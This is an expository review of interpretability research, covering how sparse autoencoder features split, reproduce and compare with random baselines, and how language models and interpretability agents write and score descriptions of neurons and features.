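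Someone who looked only at individual neurons would almost certainly have missed the Arabic script feature. Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples for every neuron and found Arabic script just once. The neuron whose activations correlate most with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The feature's direction is spread over many neurons, 27 of which have a weight, positive or negative, of at least 0.1 in size.

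They had picked this feature partly because it is easy to check, so they also compared random features and neurons in a blind rating. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored them without knowing which was which. Jermyn saw examples from 11 equal intervals of each unit's range of activations, as well as the output tokens that the unit makes more likely. The rubric gave up to

- 3 points for confidence in the interpretation
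- 5 points for how well the tokens with high activations fit it
- 3 points for how well the promoted output tokens fit it, with 1 further point available if the tokens that didn't fit had clearly weaker effects
- 3 points for how specific the interpretation was.

The maximum score was 14, because a unit with a perfect score for its output tokens could not also get the extra point. The researchers considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median score was 12 for intervals of SAE features and 0 for neurons, which means Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

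The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but it comes from one rater, who was also an author, and from 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons of a very small model. In the experiment on BERT, annotators found patterns for most neurons, but they saw only top-activating sentences, whereas Jermyn's interpretation had to fit the whole range of activations, so the two results need not conflict. Interpretations of SAE features also fitted weaker activations less well than strong ones, though the problem was milder than for neurons.

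### How features split

The number of features for a given topic grows with the dictionary. With 512 entries, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. With 4,096 entries there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more. Of the three, one responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 containing ordinary text, a pattern no one had thought to look for.

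Splitting can also produce distinctions of doubtful value. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. The sparsity penalty could produce these by combining separate features for "the" and for physics, as with A and B above. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think many of the combined features are real. A model with a dedicated feature for "the" in physics can predict the next word more sharply than one that only adds the effects of "the" and of physics.

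### Patterns that need more than one dimension

Each SAE feature is a single direction, so an SAE must split a circle or curve into several features, as it did with the character-count curve. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* demonstrates this with artificial points spread evenly around a circle. An SAE with ten features spread them around the circle, but no set of positions was more natural than another.

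The researchers looked for such shapes in language models by grouping dictionary entries that point in similar directions. For each group, they rebuilt the activations from that group's entries alone and plotted the result using PCA. They counted a two-dimensional pattern as a feature in its own right unless it could be rotated so that its two coordinates were statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or it was a mixture of simpler features that are never active together, such as separate directions for different breeds of dog. Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers scored how closely a pattern met each.

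In GPT-2, they divided about 25,000 SAE features from one layer into 1,000 groups and looked at plots of roughly 500 of them. The plots revealed the circles for weekdays and months from the first section, and another for the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, they divided 65,536 features into 2,700 groups, looked through about 2,000, and found the weekdays and months again but no other obvious cases.

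So people still had to look through thousands of plots after the automated search. Ranking the groups by the product of the two scores (with one of them reversed) could have saved much of this work, because it placed the three circles in GPT-2 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000. But the researchers could not say whether the other high-ranking groups were meaningless or just hard for people to recognise, especially if their shapes had more than two dimensions. The grouping also depends on the similarity threshold, since a value that is too low merges everything into one group and one that is too high splits the weekdays into separate groups.

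It is unclear whether the weekday circle should count as one feature or seven. Gupta and colleagues found seven separate clumps on the circle. When they moved the activation around it at a constant speed in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. A dictionary with one entry per weekday might therefore describe the states well, although it would lose the information about which days are neighbours.

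### Rediscovering known structure

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so it is hard to say what an SAE has missed. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by testing whether SAEs rediscover things that people have already labelled in images. They trained an SAE with 16,384 entries on activations from DINOv3, a vision network trained on unlabelled images. They then used a different collection of photographs, in which people had marked objects such as persons and toilets, to find the SAE feature that best matched each type of object.

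They measured each match by average precision, which is 1 if a feature activates more strongly on every patch showing the object than on any patch that doesn't. The best SAE feature scored at least 0.3 for 26 per cent of object types. The figure was 8 per cent for both PCA and a related method called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, and 3 per cent for k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. An improved SAE, which combined TopK with several nested dictionaries, reached 58 per cent.

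An SAE has an advantage in this test because it offers more candidates. The researchers tried PCA with at most 1,024 components, which gave each object far fewer chances of a good match. But k-means had 16,384 clusters and did worst, so the number of candidates can't be the whole explanation. K-means did beat the basic SAE on one measure, the share of the top 16 patches that show the same type of object (80 against 75 per cent), which is another case where top examples make a method look better than it is.

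The result also depends heavily on the network. When Beattie and colleagues applied the improved method to Perception Encoder, another vision network, the figure was 9 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for DINOv3. They suggest that the way DINOv3 learns from images produces activations that are easier to split into sparse parts.

A further test used photographs of *Heliconius* butterflies, in which different species have evolved to look almost identical. Biologists know a few subtle traits that distinguish them. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 24,800 butterfly images without naming any traits, then ranked the features by how well they separated two lookalike subspecies:

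$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|.$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images of the first and second subspecies. Pairing each image of the first with each image of the second gives $n_1 n_2$ pairs, and $U$ is the number of pairs in which the image of the first subspecies has the higher activation. If this happens in 75 per cent of pairs, the selectivity is 0.5.

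For all three pairs of subspecies, the top-ranked feature matched a known trait, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch. In each pair, three to five of the top five features matched known traits. One of the highest-ranked images turned out to show a butterfly labelled as the wrong species. A co-author who is an expert on these wings judged the matches, so it would be good to repeat the test with independent judges. Beattie and colleagues call this rediscovery and leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

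### SAEs on networks with random weights

If a method finds readable features even in a network that has learned nothing, it can't be relied on to show what a trained network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs for this problem in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. A language model then described a sample of 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active.

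In many cases, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones. A random network still gives each token its own vector, so the activations are similar whenever the word "file" appears. An SAE can find a feature for "file", and a description of that feature will predict its activations well. When Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores dropped to about the level of guessing, which supports this explanation.

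Bricken and colleagues had run a similar test in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer transformer. They too got many features for single words, but they could not make sense of the others and concluded that training creates a richer structure. The two results are compatible, because Heap and colleagues also found that random networks scored lower than trained ones among the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

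Heap and colleagues also found a clear difference between the trained and random models that the scores didn't pick up. For each feature, they measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens throughout. The researchers therefore don't claim that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. Their result is a strong objection to using a high average description score as evidence of learned features, but it gives little reason to doubt a particular feature that responds to many different words with a common meaning.

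### Different dictionaries from the same data

If SAEs uncovered the features a network really has, training one twice should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

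For one layer of a small Pythia model, 42 per cent of about 32,000 features were shared, compared with only 30 per cent of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Shared features tended to have better descriptions, but some unshared ones were also easy to describe, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains a single SAE will probably miss many features that are easy to describe.

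Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier work had found that smaller SAEs of that first type, trained on GPT-2, had more than 90 per cent of their features in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

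Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new SAE, across many models, layers and types of SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form.

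They also found that unstable features can come from a stable pattern. Suppose one SAE covers a plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, and a second SAE covers it with the same directions rotated by 60 degrees. The closest pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by Paulo and Belrose's rule the SAEs share no features, although both have found the same plane. Comparing groups of features makes more sense here than comparing single ones, but it doesn't help someone who wants to name each feature, since the names would change with the next training run.

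Leask and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no single dictionary could be the right one, even in principle. Part of their evidence is that a second SAE, trained on the directions in a dictionary, can break its features down into more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues had earlier suggested a milder view, in which dictionaries of different sizes show the same underlying features at different resolutions. On that view, a small dictionary can be a good summary and nobody needs to find the correct number of features, but a claim such as "the model has a feature for X" must specify the dictionary's size.

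### Tests against random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations whose underlying directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 entries and the correct sparsity, information that researchers don't have for a real model.

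When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other modern designs accounted for about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these, BatchTopK, found 3 out of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in a real network, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all of those were the most common ones.

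A rough calculation shows how a dictionary can rebuild activations well with the wrong directions. Out of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation usually has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, which accounts for 12 per cent of its squared length. If we keep picking the best direction for what remains, and each pick does equally well, 20 picks account for

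$$1 - 0.88^{20} \approx 92\%.$$

A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence when the dictionary is this much larger than the number of dimensions.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts fixed at or near random values. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed fixed. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the last, the encoder's weights stayed fixed, so it was largely random which tokens activated each feature. These versions came close to ordinary SAEs on four standard measures.

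| Measure | Frozen SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making precise edits to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses these measures to argue that an SAE has found the model's true features. But "frozen" overstates how random the version with movable directions is. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. That is far above the similarity of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The movable directions could therefore learn a great deal and still miss the 0.7 cut-off of Paulo and Belrose. The results show only that the measures don't distinguish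 precise directions from approximate or partly random ones, not that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

SAEs have also done poorly on practical tasks where simpler methods are available, such as probes or the difference between two groups' average activations. Korznikov and colleagues cite several results in which SAEs underperformed, including AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues. Korznikov and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAEs generalised poorly across tasks.

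It isn't surprising that supervised methods such as probes often beat SAEs. If a researcher has labelled examples of a concept, a probe can use all of them to find the best direction. An SAE is trained without labels, and its features may not divide up the activations in the way the researcher wants. For instance, Paulo and Belrose describe a problem called absorption, in which an SAE has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may then stay off for "lion", because the specific one already covers it. The SAE still reconstructs the activation well, but anyone who uses the general feature to detect words starting with L will miss "lion".

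Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. Beattie and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and colleagues (2025) that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. A probe for base64 strings that contain ordinary text would probably beat the SAE feature, but nobody would have trained one before the SAE revealed the distinction. The reply is convincing for discovery, because even an imprecise feature can alert a researcher to a pattern, and the researcher can then collect labelled examples and fit a better direction.

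SAEs mostly find common patterns, which weakens this defence. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs missed almost all the rare directions. When Beattie and colleagues tested SAEs on photographs of fish, body parts that took up fewer patches were much harder to rediscover. Patterns that people have not yet noticed are likely to be rare, so a larger dictionary may not find them without more data or examples chosen to include them.

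## How well do language models describe what a neuron responds to, compared with people?

Neurons and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features each need a description before anyone can make much use of them, and a single SAE can produce more than a million features. For language models, people wrote most of these descriptions until 2023. That year, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, write and test a description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). Researchers still use the same basic procedure, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents as the typical way to describe SAE features.

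### Predicting activations from a description

As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 excerpts of text through GPT-2 XL and kept the 20 that activated a neuron most. GPT-4 received these excerpts as lists of tokens with their activations, scaled from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A second copy of GPT-4, called the simulator, received only the description and some text, and predicted the activation on every token. Each prediction was the average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator gave each number. For example, if it gave 6 and 8 a probability of one half each, the prediction was 7.

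The description's score is the correlation between the true activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $s_i$ over $N$ tokens:

$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})(s_i-\bar{s})}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s},$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the averages and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_s$ the standard deviations. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

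Suppose a neuron responds only to months in dates of birth, but its description is "months". An eight-token excerpt contains two months, only one of which is in a date of birth. The true activation is 8 on that month and 0 on every other token, while the simulator predicts 8 on both months and 0 elsewhere. The correlation is $6/\sqrt{7 \times 12}$, or 0.65. If the month in the date of birth were the only month in the excerpt, the same description would score 1.

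An explanation's score depends on the excerpts used to test it. Most neurons are active so rarely that a random sample of text contains few examples, so Bills and colleagues often used a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, called "top-and-random". For a neuron that responds to months only in dates of birth, this mixture would contain many dates of birth but few other months, so the overly broad explanation "months" would score too high.

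They also had a more demanding test, called ablation scoring, in which they ran GPT-2 XL with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulated ones. If $D_{\text{sim}}$ is the average change this causes in the model's output probabilities, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the change from fixing the neuron at its average activation, the score is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{sim}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}.$$

The ablation score is 1 if the simulated activations work just as well as the real ones, and 0 if they work no better than a constant. Ablation scoring takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation between simulated and real activations, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

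### Scores for GPT-2's neurons

OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that GPT-4's descriptions scored at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or roughly one in 300. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 could not explain many of the interesting ones. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the researchers applied the method to larger models. Contractors who wrote descriptions for comparison did better than GPT-4. GPT-4's scores improved when it proposed possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions after seeing the activations on them, a simple form of what interpretability agents now do.

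A low score can mean that the description is bad, that the simulator can't apply it, or that the neuron has no short description. To get evidence on which explanation applies, Bills and colleagues took random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe each one, adjusted the direction to better fit the simulated activations, and repeated the process. The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 could evidently write and apply a good description when a direction had one, so the neurons themselves were probably a large part of the reason for their low scores. But the directions' high score is not evidence that the network uses them, because the procedure was designed to raise it.

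Even the descriptions with the best scores could be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons were active on all the texts that referred to the described concept and on no others. GPT-4's highest-confidence descriptions still had high error rates. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no sign that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied.

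### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator must predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced these predictions with yes-or-no questions. Because most SAE features are off on almost every token, the team reasoned that a good description should above all separate the passages where a feature is active from those where it isn't.

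In detection, a language model reads a description and five short passages, and decides which passages activate the feature. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages that don't activate it and 100 that do, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, so guessing would be right half the time. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.

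Fuzzing and detection can give different results for the same description. One feature was active on some uses of "is", and its description, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The description is good enough to recognise a wrongly marked token, but it is useless for picking out the passages where the feature is active, because nearly every passage of English contains a verb like this.

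Using Llama 3.1 70B to test descriptions of 100,000 features costs about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest version of simulation. The cheaper tests are not obviously worse. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions against passages of text, the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

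Researchers used the tests to study which examples a language model should see before it describes a feature. One feature was active on "buffer", "buff" and the television character Buffy. When the model saw only the top-activating examples, it described the concept of a buffer, which scored 0.74 on detection. When it saw examples from the whole range of activations, it included the other words, and the score rose to 0.93. But for a feature about food and leftovers, the top examples led to an accurate description that scored 0.89, while examples from the whole range led to a vague statement about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. On average, a wider range of examples helped slightly.

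### Describing effects instead of causes

Some features have a simple effect on the model's output but no simple trigger. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes words about reputation more likely, although the passages that activate it have little obvious in common. A description of its trigger would have to cover everything the model uses to predict such a word.

For features like this they introduced intervention scoring. The model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature's activation raised. A second language model then estimates the probability of the description $z$ given each continuation, and the score is the average difference

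$$S = \log p(z \mid \text{text with the feature raised}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text}).$$

If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.04, its logarithm rises by $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Raising a feature far enough can make a model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared features only at the same strength of intervention, measured by the change in the model's output probabilities.

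SAE features scored higher than random directions, and real descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. Some features that seem hard to interpret from their top-activating examples are therefore easier to describe by their effect on the model's output.

### People and models on the same features

Paulo and colleagues also compared descriptions by language models with descriptions that a person wrote for 100 features. The table gives the median scores.

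| Who wrote the description | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

The two larger models matched the person on fuzzing and detection, but the person did better on simulation. Simulation rewards predicting how strong each activation is as well as where it occurs, so the person's descriptions may have contained more of this detail. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, published an earlier version in 2024 in which a team member described 35 features. That version noted that people don't necessarily write to maximise such scores, and that descriptions that people find good might need a different test.

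These results are for SAE features. Descriptions of neurons scored much lower, even when Paulo and colleagues counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token and treated the others as off. For Llama 3.1 8B, neuron descriptions scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.53 on detection, hardly better than random descriptions. Descriptions of SAE features from the same model scored 0.81 and 0.83.

### A description for every neuron in Llama

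In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce got much better results for neurons. They described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model trained to follow instructions. The neurons are gated, so the team wrote one description for each neuron's highest activations and another for its lowest.

For each description, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 25 candidates from the top-activating excerpts. A fine-tuned Llama model served as the simulator, and the candidate with the highest simulation score became the description. Candidates for the same neuron can score very differently. In one example, a candidate about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while another that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

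Writing the descriptions cost $15,951 and scoring them cost $5,174, for a total of about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron. The person who wrote descriptions for this study needed about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that pace, describing every neuron in the model would take more than 13 years of full-time work.

Four people tried the task on a few neurons, and the one with the best scores, who was also an author, then described 100 random neurons. This person saw the same excerpts as the model and could use the simulator to improve a description. On new excerpts, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. Both averages are far above the 0.151 that Choi and colleagues cite for GPT-2, although the models, the text and the simulators also differed.

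Neurons from almost the same model look readable here but unreadable in the tests by Paulo and colleagues. This may be partly because choosing the best of 25 candidates produces better descriptions. The tests also covered different activations. During selection, Choi and colleagues scored each description on 20 top-activating excerpts and five random ones, whereas Paulo and colleagues tested the whole range. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may not represent a neuron's weaker activity. They also found neurons with descriptions about the Bible that were active on text unrelated to it.

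### What an automated scorer does to the comparison

The scores of 0.61 and 0.55 measure how well one language model can use the descriptions, which could favour the automated ones. Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator on descriptions by a similar automated explainer, so it may have been better at interpreting that style. The explainer also had 25 attempts per neuron, while the person made three on average. Testing the selected descriptions on new excerpts guards against descriptions that matched the old excerpts by chance, but not against phrasing that happens to suit the simulator.

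To address the first problem, Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the simulator, without fine-tuning it. The average scores fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones, a smaller gap than before, and the automated description scored higher for 65 of the 100 neurons. Since the descriptions had not changed, the drop from 0.61 to 0.38 in the automated average also shows how much an absolute score depends on the simulator.

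A simulator can also learn associations between words and activations that mean nothing to people, as Choi and colleagues point out. Bills and colleagues had worried about this too, and found that people did tend to prefer the descriptions with higher scores. That finding is a reason to trust large differences in score, but not a gap of 0.04 or 0.06. The evidence supports the claim that automated descriptions help a language model predict a neuron's peaks at least as much as one skilled person's descriptions do, but it doesn't establish that a person who reads the automated description will understand the neuron better.

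In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object more generally to using language models to write descriptions, because this uses one black box to explain another and the result depends on the prompt and the data set. Their alternative, WeightLens, derives descriptions from the weights without a language model. It matched or beat the usual method for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. It can't describe features that depend on context, which are often the ones that most need explaining.

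Human scorers would avoid some of these problems but are expensive and make mistakes. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that having three people check one description of a vision neuron against every image in a data set would cost about 600 dollars. They reduced the cost about 150-fold by choosing the most informative images and combining people's answers more carefully. Their crowd workers gave the best scores to weighted lists of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which beat more fluent descriptions by recent systems based on language models.

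### Why rare events are hard to describe

A description can be too narrow or too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "stop after don't" misses the cases with "won't", so its recall (the share of active passages that fit the description) is low. The description "stop" covers all the active passages but also fits many where the feature is off, so its precision (the share of fitting passages where the feature is active) is low.

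A description can seem accurate and still have very low precision. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and a scorer using the description flags 95 per cent of the active passages and 5 per cent of the others. Among 100,000 passages, the scorer would flag 95 active passages and 4,995 inactive ones, so the neuron would be active in only about 2 per cent of the flagged passages.

| | Passages | Flagged |
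|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 100 | 95 |
| Neuron not active | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged passages, or 1.9 per cent, activate the neuron. In a test with equal numbers of passages that activate the neuron and passages that don't, like the one Paulo and colleagues used, the same description would be right 95 per cent of the time. The correlation between whether a passage is flagged and whether it activates the neuron would be 0.90 in the balanced test and 0.13 in ordinary text.

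The low activity of the neuron in this example is typical, since Paulo and colleagues report that most SAE features are active in less than 0.1 per cent of their data. For even half of the flagged passages to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1 per cent. A test with 100 inactive passages can't measure a rate that low, because it would usually find no false alarms. Random inactive passages are also too easy a test. Few of them contain the word "stop", so they seldom reveal that a description is too broad.

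Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 ways of scoring descriptions can detect ones that are too narrow or too broad. They started with a correct description and either randomly removed half of the inputs that fit it or added inputs that don't belong. A sound measure should give the altered description a lower score. Correlation over a whole data set passed both tests, as did IoU, the measure of overlap from Network Dissection. Correlation on samples of top-activating and random inputs failed, as did the common practice of asking people only whether a description fits the top-activating examples.

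Rare concepts cause trouble for human scorers too. The crowd workers in *Beyond Top Activations* were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. If a concept appears in 1 per cent of images and one worker reports seeing it, the probability that it is really there is

$$\frac{0.87 \times 0.01}{0.87 \times 0.01 + 0.13 \times 0.99} \approx 6\%.$$

If three workers independently agree, it rises to 75 per cent. So some of the false alarms in any test of a description may come from errors by the scorer rather than flaws in the description.

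### Whether a unit responds to new examples

A more direct check is to write new text that fits a description and see whether it activates the unit. *SAEExplainer* (2026) includes such a test, where a language model writes varied sentences of 15 to 30 words that should strongly activate a feature. EleutherAI tried a similar test on 300 descriptions, and for a significant fraction of them, the generated text did not activate the feature.

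A failure could mean that the description is wrong or that the feature misses some examples of its concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separated these causes by leaving out the description. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

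Tian and colleagues studied an SAE with about a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 2,061 features they tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 (6 per cent) were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (2 per cent) on at most a fifth. They call this "many", and it could mean tens of thousands of such features in the whole SAE, though a typical readable feature has high sensitivity.

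To check whether the new passages were just bad examples, people compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83 per cent of genuine examples. The failures were therefore mostly due to the features rather than to bad passages.

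High sensitivity doesn't rule out the low precision in the example above. Tian and colleagues used passages written to be clear cases, whereas a scorer reading ordinary text must also judge a vast number of doubtful ones. They also tested only fairly common features that stayed active when they cut the passage down to about 20 tokens. This excluded 79 per cent of the features in the largest SAEs, so the results provide little evidence about rare features or those that depend on a long context.

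Sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. One likely reason is absorption, in which a general feature stays off because a more specific one activates instead. But Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions scored slightly higher for a dictionary of 131,000 features than for one of 16,000. The features of a larger dictionary can therefore seem easier to describe even though they respond less reliably to what the descriptions name.

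## Can AI systems carry out the search themselves?

The language models in the previous section usually wrote a description from a fixed set of examples without testing it. Someone who suspects that a neuron responds only to months in dates of birth could test this by writing a sentence that mentions a month in another context and checking the activation. An interpretability agent can do this too, because it has tools for running text through the network and reading the result. In a second approach, researchers train a language model to translate activations directly into text.

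### How an agent tests a description

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents such an agent for SAE features, with GPT-5 in every role. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate a feature most and writes four competing hypotheses. It then writes a test sentence for each hypothesis, and a program runs the sentence through the network and returns the feature's activation. Based on the result, GPT-5 accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, revises it, or keeps it and tries another sentence. Once it has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or the rounds run out, it combines the accepted ones into a description.

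One of the features was in layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Neuronpedia, a website with automatic descriptions for many SAEs, described it as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". The agent tested "won't" and "don't", measured no activation, and concluded that the feature responds to the ending of "can't". Examples of "can't" fit both descriptions, so the agent needed a counterexample to tell them apart. Another feature responded to locks in program code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. The agent checked that it did not activate on a sentence about a door lock.

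Han and colleagues compared the agent with Neuronpedia's method, also using GPT-5, on ten random features from each of four layers in three models. The first measure was how often new sentences, written by a language model from the description, activated the feature at least half as strongly as the best original example. The second was the correlation between simulated and real activations, described in the previous section. The table gives the averages over the four layers.

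| Model | New sentences: Neuronpedia | New sentences: agent | Correlation: Neuronpedia | Correlation: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The agent's success rate with new sentences was about twice as high, but this test closely resembles what the agent does while it works. Narrow descriptions also do well on it. If a feature responds strongly to "can't" and weakly to several other things, sentences with "can't" will pass every time, even though the description omits the rest. The correlation covers text with high, medium and low activations, so such omissions lower it more, and the agent's improvement on this measure was much smaller.

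*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) describes a similar agent and reports 7.7 per cent greater prediction accuracy than existing methods on SAE features that are hard to interpret. The researchers could not make sense of one feature until the agent found that it was active on tokens that represent conceptual parallelism. The paper argues that some features may seem uninterpretable only because nobody can describe them well in one attempt.

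### Describing neurons with several meanings

A single description fits a polysemantic neuron poorly. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore has GPT-4o write a broad description of a neuron and split it into separate conditions. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording, and GPT-4o rewrites one condition from each group for up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o is shown how well earlier versions predicted the neuron's activation and writes eight versions. Unlike SAGE, NeuronScope does not generate new text to test these versions.

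They applied this to neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, choosing the 200 most frequently active ones in each of four layers. Rewriting raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 compared with the same system without rewriting, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the system selects the highest-scoring versions.

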